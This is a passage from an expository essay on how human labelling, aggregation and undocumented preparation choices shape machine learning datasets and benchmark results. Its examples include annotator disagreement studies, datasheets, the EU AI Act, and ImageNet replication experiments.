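In-house safety experts had also rated the conversations. Their label differed from the majority label of the other annotators in 34% of cases. In 30% the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in only 4% was it the reverse. Random mistakes are unlikely to produce such a lopsided split. The experts, who write the guidelines for this kind of rating, seem to have applied a stricter standard, so a developer can't choose between the two sets of labels by working out which group was careless. The conversations were deliberately provocative, and the two groups would probably differ less over ordinary ones.

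Differences can also follow age, gender and education. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) found this in ratings of how offensive people would find certain Reddit comments. Annotators under 30 gave a comment sneering at women's studies the maximum of 5, while most of those over 50 gave it 1. But one annotator in their early fifties also gave it 5, so age doesn't reliably predict an annotator's rating. Stereotypes are also unreliable, since men on average rated the comments slightly more offensive than women did (1.77 against 1.58).

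Munir and colleagues draw the most sweeping conclusion from research of this kind, describing majority vote as "a primary site of demographic discrimination" and saying that it typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. The arithmetic supports a narrower claim, that a vote favours whichever view is most common among the annotators. Smart and colleagues point out that most annotation workers live in the Global South. If these workers' labels reflect Western views, the instructions are a likelier cause than the vote.

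The way Munir and colleagues chose their 346 papers may also have tilted the review towards this conclusion. They searched 30,897 conference papers for keywords, then screened the matches by hand. The keywords included technical terms such as "label noise", but also "epistemic justice" and "positionality", which critics of current practice are more likely to use. More than half of the chosen papers (187) came from two conferences on how people use computers. Only 18 came from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, where they filtered papers more strictly. The review doesn't give the proportion of machine learning teams that rely on majority vote.

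One of its examples complicates the argument. Annotators labelling hate speech from conflict zones disagreed in up to 71% of cases, and Munir and colleagues report that only discussion among local experts could settle them. The experts understood the context, so some of the disagreement presumably arose because annotators lacked knowledge, such as the meaning of a local slur. Preserving every label would have kept many errors of this kind.

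### Mistakes hidden in the variation

Carelessness and unclear instructions also cause disagreement, and labels alone aren't enough to distinguish it from honest differences. Aroyo and colleagues looked for signs of carelessness by checking how often each annotator finished a conversation in less than half, a third or a quarter of the median time of 120 seconds, and whether anyone had given every conversation the same label. Unlike PLLuM's screening, these checks don't penalise unusual opinions. They are still rough, because skilled annotators can work quickly and distracted ones can take a long time. Timing also can't show whether a careful person misunderstood a badly written question. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere beliefs from noise needs more work.

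Weber-Genzel and colleagues had annotators look for their own mistakes. Four people read 500 pairs of statements and decided whether the first made the second true, made it false or left it open. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, the same four judged all 1,933 reasons without seeing who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had chosen it rejected their own reason for it.

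In one pair, the first statement was that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second was that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators wrote that the first statement left this open because it gives only the lowest price. Another wrote that the second statement was false because 5 or 6 cents is not $5. On rereading, that annotator rejected this reason, but two of the others accepted it, so a majority vote among the others would have kept the label.

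By this test, 188 of the 500 pairs (37.6%) contained at least one error. Removing labels that their own annotators had rejected raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. When the researchers instead kept only labels that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, alpha rose to 0.69. Some of the second increase was inevitable, because deleting labels that people reject leaves the ones they agree on. The pairs still had an average of 1.28 different labels each, down from 1.76.

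The pairs came from ChaosNLI's collection of divisive problems, so the error rate in an ordinary dataset could be lower. Annotators may also have rejected a reasonable answer because they had just read a better one. But anyone who treated all the original labels as legitimate perspectives would have been defending many that the annotators who chose them later rejected.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same data to test whether the task has one shared truth. They distinguish four sources of variation and illustrate most of them with remarks that annotators might find offensive. Some items are hard for everyone, such as "Oh, that's just perfect" without context. Some annotators have a stable weakness, such as missing sarcasm. Anyone can make mistakes when tired. Two people may also have different standards, so that one always counts "You're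 being ridiculous" as offensive and the other never does.

Their test examines who accepts whose reasons. If some items are simply hard, acceptance should vary mostly from item to item. If people interpret the statements differently, some pairs of annotators should consistently accept each other's reasons more than other pairs do. Chew and colleagues estimated how much each factor contributed:

| Source of variation in whether a judge accepted a reason | Variance |
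|---|---|
| How strict the judge was | 1.16 |
| The item | 0.94 |
| The particular pair of author and judge | 0.23 |
| Who wrote the reason | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the task fits individual truths better than a single shared one, but these figures don't fully support this. They had said that in a task with individual truths, the variances for authors and for pairs would far exceed the variance for items, and both turned out much smaller. The largest figure measures strictness, and a strict judge may understand a sentence exactly as a lenient one does. They also caution that two annotators may agree because they share a bad habit, such as relying on the words that two statements have in common.

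Another result from Chew and colleagues gives more support to the idea of individual truths. On ambiguous items, annotators departed from the consensus more often but were less likely to reject their own reasons later. Annotators who had simply made mistakes would be expected to reject them. But the study used the annotations themselves to decide which items were ambiguous, which could have produced some of this pattern. It also had only four annotators and one task, and few other datasets contain the repeated judgements needed for this test.

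### Training on the disagreement

A team that can't fully separate labellers' mistakes from their views may still do better by keeping all the labels. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) compares image models trained on majority labels with models trained on soft labels. Soft labels added 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points of accuracy on a dataset of ambiguous images, and less on the mostly clear digits of MNIST. In both cases, an answer counted as correct if it matched the most common human label, so information about the minority helped the models predict the majority. For example, if six people see a 4 and four see a 9, their labels show that the image has features of both digits, and that information is lost if the image is labelled only "4".

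In 2022 Plank reported that learning directly from uncombined labels had shown more promise with images than with language. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on four text datasets in which 15 teams tried to predict the distribution of labels for each text, the label each annotator would give, or both. The three best teams predicted individual annotators' labels first and built the distributions from those predictions.

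How well systems predicted individual people's labels depended heavily on the dataset. In one, 506 people had judged whether replies on social media were ironic. Always guessing the most common answer got 31.6% of their labels wrong, and the best system got 28.9% wrong. Another dataset used the first round of labels from *VariErr NLI*, in which four people had labelled every item and explained their choices. The best system reduced the error rate there from 34.5% to 12.4%. Labels are evidently much easier to predict when they come from four people who have each explained hundreds of answers than when they come from several hundred people who have explained none.

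The overall winner gave a language model as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt. These labels helped a great deal, but adding the annotator's demographic details made almost no difference. Another team, using a smaller model, got better results by including nationality and ethnicity. Leonardelli and colleagues note that every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show whether any system could predict a new annotator's labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites evidence that the label distributions language models produce only partly match human disagreement, which limits their use as a substitute for missing human labels.

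A website must either leave a comment up or take it down, even if it has kept every label. Majority vote sets the threshold at 50%, often without anyone having chosen it. A site that keeps the distribution of labels could set the threshold at 25% and remove the comment that offends 30% of its users, or set it at 40% and leave that comment up. Another approach, jury learning, lets developers choose the make-up of an imaginary jury and predicts its verdict. Munir and colleagues report that changing the jury altered 14% of decisions about toxic comments, so a site could focus its arguments about who should decide on a fairly small share of comments.

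### Asking annotators where they stand

A distribution shows how many people objected but not what they objected to. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger and colleagues tried to find out by studying 30 crowdworkers and interviewing five of them afterwards. The workers first named their ethnicity, gender and any disability, and noted how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. Finally, they highlighted the passages that had influenced their ratings, tagged each with the parts of their identity that seemed relevant, and explained the connection.

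A beauty advertisement promised "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". One woman wrote that this made her feel good, because she was unhappy with her skin. Another took it to mean that she wasn't pretty enough for society. A team with only their ratings could have seen that they differed, but not that both were describing how they felt about their own looks, which doesn't quite answer a question about fairness.

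The exercise also prompted second thoughts. One worker rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers would exclude people who speak English perfectly as a second language. Her first rating was arguably an oversight rather than her perspective, and a dataset that recorded it as her view would have misrepresented her. The tags were less dependable than the explanations. For example, the same worker objected that people on low incomes couldn't afford the beauty product, but tagged the passage with her gender.

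It isn't surprising that people mentioned their identity, since the task required it and the researchers had filled both texts with cues about discrimination. No comparison group rated the texts without reflecting, so the study can't show how often reflection changes a rating. The researchers also didn't train a model on the results. The study does show that an explanation can help tell a mistake from an opinion when a label can't, much as the written reasons did in *VariErr NLI*.

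Explanations are expensive, though. The workers took 32 minutes on average and earned £9 an hour, or £2.40 per text. At that rate, five annotators for each of 10,000 texts would cost £120,000, although part of the time went on an introduction that workers wouldn't need to repeat. Some workers also found the task emotionally difficult. One man found it painful to recall his childhood, and a woman felt guilty about her advantages as a White person. Others wrote almost nothing, perhaps because they didn't want to discuss their lives with a stranger for that pay. Someone who combined enough of the personal details workers gave could identify them. Arzberger and colleagues suggest reserving the method for high-stakes or morally complicated material.

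## How do the choices go unrecorded, and does documentation help?

The workers in Arzberger and colleagues' study wrote a reason for each rating. Most projects collect only labels, and a team that has five people label each comment often publishes only the majority label. Anyone who downloads the data then cannot tell whether all five annotators found a comment offensive or only three did.

Muller and Strohmayer (2022), in *Forgetting Practices in the Data Sciences*, argue that each stage of data preparation hides the earlier ones. They don't object to forgetting as such. Programmers constantly use code without thinking about how it works, but they can inspect it if something goes wrong, whereas data workers usually can't inspect the earlier stages of their data. When one data worker fills the gaps in a table with estimates and saves it, the next can't tell the estimates from the measurements.

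An unrecorded step can also change what the next step does. Suppose the bank with 200 missing incomes fills each gap with $40,000. The other 800 incomes also average $40,000, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $20,000. A second analyst then deletes every income more than three standard deviations above the average, assuming these are typing errors. For the 800 known incomes alone, the cut-off would be $100,000. But the 200 identical values reduce the standard deviation to about $17,900 and lower the cut-off to about $93,700. The second analyst therefore deletes a real customer who earns $95,000, and neither analyst knows that the first one's estimates caused it.

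Many analysts work in computational notebooks, which hold code and ordinary text side by side, so they could explain their choices next to the code. But Muller and Strohmayer cite an analysis of a million notebooks in which such explanations were fairly scarce. Analysts also try several ways of cleaning the same data, so a colleague who has all the code may still not know which attempt produced the final table. Muller and Strohmayer cite another study in which programmers wanted help with their own files, including the request "Find me how I cleaned the data from start to finish".

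The paper is an essay that argues from how data work is organised, and it doesn't measure how often a forgotten step causes harm. The details that researchers leave out of their publications are easier to count.

### Who labelled this?

Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, read a random sample of 200 papers that mentioned machine learning, from fields as far apart as medicine and linguistics. The papers dated from 2013 to 2018, and 45 of them involved new labels made by people. Geiger had also led an earlier audit, *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), of 164 papers on Twitter data, 74 of which had new human labels. Many authors in both samples gave no information on basic points:

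| What the authors left out | Papers on Twitter data (74) | Papers from many fields (45) |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the labelling | 18 (24%) | 19 (42%) |
| What instructions the labellers had | 35 (47%) | 22 (49%) |
| Whether several people labelled each item | 34 (46%) | 31 (69%) |
| How the labellers trained | 63 (85%) | 38 (84%) |
| A link to the labelled data | 66 (89%) | 40 (89%) |

The authors of 11 of the Twitter papers had hired crowdworkers, and none of them mentioned what they paid.

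These omissions don't prove that anyone worked carelessly. Researchers may have trained their annotators well and then cut the description to save space. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* raises the possibility that reviewers sometimes ask for such cuts. The papers are also old, so the percentages may have changed.

Geiger and colleagues labelled the papers they audited, and they published details of their own labelling that most of those papers had left out of theirs. Averaged across the questions, all their labellers gave the same first answer for only 48% of the papers. Usually someone had missed a passage that the others had found. The team resolved disagreements by discussion, and the team leader decided when that failed. The final counts alone show little sign of these disagreements.

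Of the 103 papers that used human labels, 58 relied entirely on labels that others had already produced. A reader who wants to know how people made those labels has to look up the earlier paper, which may not explain it either.

The questions about labellers didn't apply when a script had produced the labels, as in 38 of the 141 papers that presented a new classifier. Geiger and colleagues give the example of researchers who label patients by searching medical records for blood pressure above a set level. Someone chooses that level, and the script then labels each patient without further human judgment. In 2017 American cardiologists lowered their threshold for high blood pressure from 140 to 130. A script that follows the old guideline labels a patient at 135 healthy, while one that follows the new guideline labels the same patient ill. The researchers can truthfully call either set of labels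 automatic and have no labeller to name.

Even papers that introduce a new dataset often devote little space to describing it. In *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton examined 114 papers that introduced computer vision datasets. On average, only 41% of a paper's paragraphs were about the dataset, but in most papers the share was either nearly all or almost none. Ninety-seven of the papers also presented a new method, which often got more space than the dataset because data work has low standing. Only three of the datasets had a DOI, a permanent identifier that helps others find and cite a dataset.

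Counting paragraphs is a crude way to measure documentation, because a single paragraph can include the annotators' names and the wording of their instructions, which ten paragraphs about file formats would leave out.

### Data that outlives its purpose

People can overlook even a well-documented choice when they reuse data for another purpose. The task in the UCI repository's *Adult* dataset, which comes from a 1994 US census survey, is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Researchers later adopted the dataset to test whether algorithms treat men and women, or Black and White people, fairly. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Retiring Adult* that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of income overall but the 89th among women. A program that predicts an income of $50,000 or less for every woman would therefore be right for about 89% of them. The threshold appears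 in the dataset's description, but a researcher comparing fairness methods has little reason to ask why it is $50,000, or whether a gap between men and women would look different at $30,000.

Part of the record of how MNIST was made was lost. Its makers built this benchmark of small handwritten digits from a larger collection by the US standards agency NIST, using digits that Census Bureau employees and high-school students had written. When Yadav and Bottou (2019) tried to repeat the conversion in *Cold Case*, they found that nobody knew the exact steps any more, so they had to work them out by comparing the finished digits with the originals. They also reconstructed 50,000 test digits that the makers had prepared but never distributed.

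The reconstruction was close enough that models scored about the same on it, so the missing steps mattered little to anyone who only wanted to compare scores. They would matter more to a bank using a model trained on MNIST to read cheques, because it would have to process its own scans in exactly the same way.

### How ImageNet was made

ImageNet, the image collection behind much of the progress in computer vision since 2012, is better documented than most datasets. *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (2021), a critical history of the project, commends its creators for being open about their methods. By 2011, ImageNet had 21,841 categories and more than 14 million images, compared with 20 categories and 19,737 images in its main predecessor.

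Li's team took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words that the psychologist George Miller developed in the 1980s. WordNet groups words by kind, so a greyhound is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal. The team entered each category's name into image search engines, in English and in translation, and collected tens of thousands of candidate pictures for each. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small payments for short tasks, then checked whether each picture matched its category. By Li's count, about 49,000 people in 167 countries took part.

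The number of votes a picture in ImageNet needed depended on its category because, as the team explained when it announced the dataset in 2009, people recognise a cat more easily than a Burmese cat. For each category, at least ten workers voted on each picture in a first batch, and the team used their votes to estimate how far it could trust later ones. It then collected votes on each remaining picture until it was confident enough.

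Suppose half of the candidate pictures for "cat" show cats, and workers say yes to 90% of these and to 10% of the others. Two yes votes then make it about 99% likely that a picture shows a cat. For "Burmese cat", suppose half of the candidates are Burmese, and workers say yes to 80% of these but also to 50% of other cats. It then takes seven yes votes in a row to pass 95%. Collecting more votes for harder categories is a sensible way to spend money on accuracy, but if nearly everyone mistakes a certain brown cat for a Burmese, extra votes will only make the team more confident of the mistake.

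The ImageNet team never specified which search engines it had used, according to *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024). Engineers at those companies had decided what made a picture relevant to a word, in the way Gillespie described, so their judgement helped to choose the images before any worker saw one. The downloadable dataset gives each picture's category but not the workers' votes, so users can't separate the obvious cases from the marginal ones. *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* could draw on talks and papers by the researchers, but on hardly any texts by the labellers.

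Workers also had no way to object to a category, because they could only accept or reject a picture. WordNet has many nouns for people, such as "debtor" and "snob", that describe things a photograph can't show. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen's *Excavating AI* discusses a picture of a child in sunglasses that ImageNet filed under "failure, loser". A worker who found this absurd could have rejected the picture, but that would have recorded only that this child didn't fit the category.

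The instructions also settled other questions that users rarely hear about. According to a 2020 study cited by Luccioni and Crawford, workers had to ignore any other objects in the picture. A photograph of a dog on a sofa could be labeled "sofa", and a model that answered "dog" would be marked wrong. Another team reviewed the images used to check models in the ImageNet competition. It allowed several labels per picture and left about 3,500 pictures with no label.

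Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) explain in *Bringing the People Back In* why users seldom examine the choices behind a dataset. Once a dataset works well enough for everyday research, people take it for granted, like any other tool. Denton and colleagues compare benchmarks to the fruit fly, which biologists study partly because it is cheap and easy to handle. Biologists know that a fly is not a person, but people who train models on ImageNet can more easily forget that its 21,841 categories reflect choices about how to divide up what can be seen.

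### Scans that were too easy

Hidden processing can also make a model look much better than it is. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures how much of each pattern, from coarse to fine, the image contains, and a computer turns these measurements into a picture. Scans are slow, so researchers develop methods to reconstruct the picture from a fraction of the measurements. Since raw measurements are hard to get, many researchers download finished pictures from public databases and calculate measurements from those.

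The finished pictures may already have gone through processing that the researchers don't know about. Scanners, for example, often enlarge a picture by adding zeros in place of fine-detail measurements that they never took. If a scanner takes 256 × 256 measurements and pads them to 512 × 512, three quarters of the values that a researcher later calculates from the picture will be zero or close to it. A method for filling in missing values will easily get most of these right.

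*Implicit data crimes* (Shimron et al., 2022) tested three established reconstruction methods on scans processed to different degrees, either by adding zeros or by JPEG compression. The measured error fell as the amount of processing increased, by 25 to 48% in some cases. A hospital that applied the methods to raw measurements from its own scanner would not get this improvement, because it comes from the processing of the test data.

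The pictures were fine for their original purposes, such as studying anatomy. As with the poaching model, testing on held-back data couldn't have revealed the problem. A note listing the processing steps would have given careful users a chance to avoid it.

### Datasheets

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed attaching such notes to every dataset, modeled on the datasheets that describe how electronic components perform and what they are for. Their template is a list of questions about why the makers created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and who should use it. Others have proposed similar documents called "data statements" and "nutrition labels." MRI researchers could have learned about the added zeros from a completed datasheet, and another could have preserved the recipe for MNIST.

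*Documenting Computer Vision Datasets* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2021) considers datasheets helpful but insufficient. It returns to the fieldwork in Buenos Aires and Sofia and draws on 30 interviews, including some with engineers who order labels. One datasheet question from Gebru and colleagues is whether a dataset identifies any subpopulations, for instance by race. The client that ordered the faces project could answer yes and list its seven ethnicities without having to explain why it chose them.

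Another client asked the same company in Sofia to collect pictures of faces for identity checks. The client wanted five ethnicities: "Caucasian, African, Middle Eastern, Latin American and Asian". An annotator from Damascus would fit one of these classes but would have no obvious place in the other client's dataset. Even if each client filled in its datasheet accurately, a user who read both would still not know why the lists differ.

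Miceli and colleagues want documentation to cover the relations between the people who make a dataset, including who chose the categories and why, who could overrule whom, and how the group settled disagreements. Of the six documentation schemes they compared, only one covered the reasons for the categories, and only one covered how people resolved discrepancies. They want everyone who works on the dataset to contribute to the documentation, including annotators.

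The interviews make it hard to see who would pay for documentation. Anna, the intern in Sofia, said records might become more transparent "if the customer demands it," but she had never heard of a customer who did. Eva, the founder, had to protect her clients' confidential information. An engineer at an American start-up said the company had more valuable things to do. Nati, in Buenos Aires, gave the example that if a client buys 80 hours of work, spending 20 of them on documentation would use a quarter of the budget.

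Both companies nevertheless kept records when these served a purpose. The Sofia company wrote down what each client had ordered, partly so that the client couldn't add new demands later. The Buenos Aires company recorded what percentage of a team's work was wrong and who had made each mistake, even if someone corrected it before the client noticed. These records would help an auditor find annotators who had departed from the instructions, but would be of little use for judging whether the instructions made sense.

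Muller and Strohmayer want the software to do more of the recording. It would keep a history of every change to a value, with the reason where appropriate, so that the bank's second analyst could see which 200 incomes were estimates. It could also count how many people from each social group an analyst had deleted from the data, and warn the analyst when the number passed a limit they had set. Analysts could trace their own changes, but managers would see only that somebody had changed the data. This would make the history harder to use against workers than the error records in Buenos Aires. But the anonymity would also hide some of what Miceli and colleagues want to know, since the history may not show whether a junior analyst made a change or a client insisted on it.

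### A legal duty

Several people Miceli and colleagues interviewed thought laws would give companies a good reason to document their work. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act does this for providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Providers must have suitable practices for design choices, the origin of data, and preparation steps such as labelling, cleaning and aggregation. They must also address their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". Under this rule, the developers who used the cost of care to stand for patients' needs would have had to state that assumption.

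The article also requires datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their purpose. A bank can check whether it has mistyped an income, but what counts as an error in labels for offensive jokes is much less clear. A provider could drop the annotators who disagreed, then satisfy an inspector by pointing to the high agreement among those who remained.

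The Act also requires providers to describe their labelling and cleaning methods in technical documentation. This documentation is mainly for the authorities, so researchers who reuse the data may never see it.

As adopted in 2024, the Act would apply these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even on the original timetable, companies would have had these duties for only four months by December 2026, too short a time to show whether Article 10 changes how they prepare data.

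### Who fills in the forms, and who reads them?

Voluntary documentation is uneven. Hugging Face, a platform where people share datasets and models, provides a template for a "dataset card". *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) analysed 7,433 of these cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had a card with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of the datasets that nobody had downloaded. A good card may attract users, or the makers of popular datasets may take more trouble over documentation. Even in the cards for popular datasets, the section on what to consider before using the data made up only 2.1% of the text.

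By at least one measure, developers of the largest models disclose less than they used to. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their models, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the subjects on which companies revealed least. Some of the questions changed between the two years, so part of the drop may come from a harder test.

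A datasheet with every section filled in can still be wrong, because its writers can only report what they know. Orr and Crawford (2024), in *Building Better Datasets*, point out that large projects divide the work among so many people that no one person can vouch for all of it. One of the creators of WorldStrat, a collection of satellite images, found only by looking through the images by hand that some had black bars, caused by a mismatch between two map coordinate systems. A datasheet written honestly before that check would not have mentioned them.

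*Garbage In, Garbage Out?* suggests that a reader with enough money and similar annotators should be able to repeat essentially the same labelling, which is a stricter standard than a completed form. MNIST's makers did not leave enough information for others to repeat their processing exactly. ImageNet's makers did better. In 2019 a team could follow the original procedure to make a new test set, though models scored lower on it than on the original.

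Very few studies have tested whether the documentation that dataset makers write changes what users do. In 2021, Karen Boyd published an experiment in which 23 machine learning engineers thought aloud while they worked on a problem with a dataset that Boyd had chosen for its ethical faults. The eleven who had a datasheet opened it, and they brought up ethical issues earlier and more often than the others.

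This is encouraging, but the engineers were talking to a researcher and had no product to deliver. Noticing a problem is also easier than giving up a convenient dataset because of it. For instance, researchers still train models on the merged mushroom labels, although the UCI repository discloses the merging.

ImageNet is a larger example of how users respond to a known problem. After Crawford and Paglen's criticism and the debate that followed, the ImageNet team reviewed the 2,832 categories for people, removed those that were offensive or that a picture couldn't show, and kept 158. It published its reasons and released the new version in 2021. Luccioni and Crawford later checked 65 models in a widely used library of computer vision models. Twenty dated from after the release, but only one of the 65 used the new version. Another 24 used the 2011 version, which the official website no longer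 offers.

Many of these developers didn't have to choose between the two versions, because their models use a subset of ImageNet with only three categories for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. But 27 of the models used some form of the full dataset, and only one of those used the corrected version. Some developers may not have known about the corrected version. Others had a good reason to keep using the original even if they knew the criticism well, since a new model's score is easier to compare with earlier scores when all the models were trained on the same images.

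## How much do the choices change the results?

Developers who keep using an old version of ImageNet to compare scores assume that its makers' choices don't distort the comparison. This is a form of the second claim about neutrality, that people make choices when preparing data but those choices don't affect the results. One way to test this claim is to prepare the data again and see what changes.

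In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to build a second ImageNet test set as similar to the first as possible. They searched the photo website Flickr, as ImageNet's makers had, for pictures from about the same years, and paid workers on Mechanical Turk to check them using the original instructions. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and selected those that showed, for example, a goldfish. At least ten workers judged each picture. The team then chose ten pictures for each of 1,000 categories and removed by hand any that didn't match their category.

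Models scored roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures. The best one fell from 83% to 72%. Chance can't explain this, because a score based on 10,000 pictures should be accurate to within about one point.

The better models lost slightly less accuracy on the new pictures than the weaker ones did. A model that was one point ahead of another on the old pictures was, on average, 1.1 points ahead on the new ones. This is evidence against the explanation that developers had spent years adjusting their models to the old test pictures, because the newest models should then have lost the most.

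Recht and colleagues suspected that the cause was the way they had selected the pictures. They built two more test sets from the same candidates, changing only the rule for using the workers' votes:

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average share of workers who accepted them | Change in models' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Match the acceptance rates of the original pictures | 73% | −11.8 points |
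| Use pictures that at least 70% of workers accepted | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Use the ten most widely accepted pictures in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

Each rule is defensible, and the pictures in all three sets match their labels. Yet moving from the first rule to the last raised the average score by about 14 points. This is about as large as the gap between the best and worst image models of the same general type developed since AlexNet, whose success on ImageNet in 2012 started the current era of computer vision.

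### Eight workers out of ten

The first rule matched the new pictures to the originals on how many workers accepted them, but the new pictures were still harder. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that this happened because Recht and colleagues had matched the pictures on the votes of ten workers, which give only a rough estimate of how workers in general would judge a picture.

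Engstrom and colleagues explain the problem with two piles of coins. Coins in the first pile always land heads, while those in the second are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and picks out the fair coins that landed heads each time, about one in a thousand. Their results so far match those of the trick coins, but another ten flips would show that they are ordinary.

The same thing can happen with pictures. Suppose every picture is either clear, in which case 90% of workers accept it, or doubtful, in which case 50% do. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their collection, so say 80% of their pictures are clear, compared with 20% of the new candidates from Flickr. Now take a picture from each source that eight out of ten workers accepted.

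1. A clear picture gets exactly eight votes 19.4% of the time, and a doubtful one 4.4% of the time. Eight votes are therefore about 4.4 times as likely for a clear picture.
2. In ImageNet, clear pictures outnumber doubtful ones by four to one. The odds that this picture is clear are 4 × 4.4, or about 17.6 to 1, which is a probability of 95%.
3. Among the candidates, doubtful pictures outnumber clear ones by four to one. The odds are 4.4 / 4, or 1.1 to 1, which is a probability of only 52%.

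A team that matches pictures by their votes will therefore replace a group that is nearly all clear with one that is almost half doubtful. If a model classifies 90% of clear pictures and 60% of doubtful ones correctly, it will score 88% on the first group and 76% on the second.

To test this explanation, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture. In the original experiment, the new pictures had a slightly higher acceptance rate than the old ones (73% against 71%), but in the fresh votes their rate was lower (80.7% against 85.2%). The researchers then estimated how the models would have scored if the two sets had matched. Only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point gap remained, give or take 1.5. When they repeated the matching with five of the original workers' votes per picture instead of ten, the noisier estimates widened the gap from 12 points to 14, as expected if the explanation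 is right.

Part of the remaining gap may have a similar cause. Some workers accept more pictures than others regardless of what the pictures show, and the correction didn't account for this. Workers' standards may also have changed over the years. Workers from both periods had accepted the pictures in the original set, while only the later workers had accepted the new ones.

The correction shows that the models cope with new pictures better than the first result suggested. It doesn't support the claim that preparation makes no difference, because the eight points it explains depend on how many workers looked at each picture and how the team used their votes. The acceptance rate for the original pictures also rose from 71% to 85% between the two experiments. Engstrom and colleagues had roughly doubled the pay and admitted only workers with good records, and they think changes of this kind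 explain the difference. Rejections fell by about half when other workers judged the same pictures, though someone who saw only the first rejection rate, 29%, might well blame the pictures.

### The same winners

The order of the models hardly changed in any of this, and for researchers who propose a new method, the order matters more than the score. In Recht and colleagues' experiment, the model ranked first on the old pictures came third on the new ones, and the one ranked fourth came first, but their scores on the old pictures were nearly tied. AlexNet came 64th on both.

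Recht and colleagues suggest thinking of each picture as having a level of difficulty and each model as having a level of skill. A model is more likely to be right when its skill exceeds the picture's difficulty. Harder pictures then lower every model's score, but more skilful models still do better than less skilful ones. The researchers offer this as an illustration and don't claim it is the true explanation.

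Their second test set was a close copy of the first, and a less similar dataset might have changed the order. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, therefore built a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could make it while keeping the same size, 1,000 categories with 1,000 pictures each. They took the categories from WordNet, excluding ImageNet's own, and the pictures from LAION-5B, an enormous set of captioned images. A language model compared each caption with the dictionary definition of a category, and they kept the pictures whose captions came closest. No person checked the pictures, and many of the labels are wrong as a result.

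Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known model designs on this dataset from scratch. Because they knew which ranking they might hope to see, they decided in advance how much to adjust each model. The scores ranged from about 40% to 60%, far lower than the 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in the same order on both datasets. The relative gains also matched, with the best design scoring about 1.5 times as high as AlexNet on each.

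The strongest evidence that the choices can be harmless comes from Salaudeen and Hardt, who conclude that clean labels may not be necessary for measuring progress. ImageNet's makers collected votes from tens of thousands of people to get their labels right, but the field might have picked the same winning model designs with a dataset that nobody had checked.

The two datasets are still similar in that both consist of pictures from the web, each labeled with one noun from WordNet. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) examined datasets collected for practical purposes, including photographs from wildlife cameras and pictures of cassava leaves. On several of them, a model's average accuracy on the others predicted its rank better than its ImageNet accuracy did. ImageNet accuracy therefore doesn't reflect some of what makes a model good at such tasks.

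Small leads between models are also less secure than large ones. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* reports that the differences between models shrank when experts listed every acceptable label for a picture instead of one. One would expect this if some models had gained part of their lead by predicting which of several reasonable labels ImageNet's makers had used.

### What a stable ranking protects

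Researchers can rely on ImageNet with some confidence to tell which of two designs is better, at least if the designs differ clearly and the task involves ordinary pictures from the web. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* accepts this use but is much more cautious about the scores themselves.

Suppose a museum wants to label its photographs automatically and needs at least 80% accuracy. The best design in Salaudeen and Hardt's experiment reaches 85% on ImageNet but only 60% on ImageNot. The museum can use the designs' ranking to choose which to try first, but not to tell whether any of them is accurate enough to use.

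Models can also score differently on two datasets with the same categories. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (Shirali and Hardt, 2023) recreated ImageNet by searching for captions that matched its categories. The pictures within a category were much more varied than in the original, and models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on them.

Comparisons between models and people depend just as much on these choices. Recht and colleagues ran a small check with CIFAR-10, another picture benchmark they had rebuilt. People did about as well on the new pictures as on the old ones, even when the researchers used the pictures that were hardest for models. A team could therefore make a model look closer to or further from human performance by choosing different correctly labelled pictures for the test.

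*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports a more reassuring result. When people judged models' answers directly, on average they could not tell the best models' answers from ImageNet's own labels. But the models also seemed to get part of their accuracy from features of ImageNet's pictures that people don't notice and that may be missing elsewhere.

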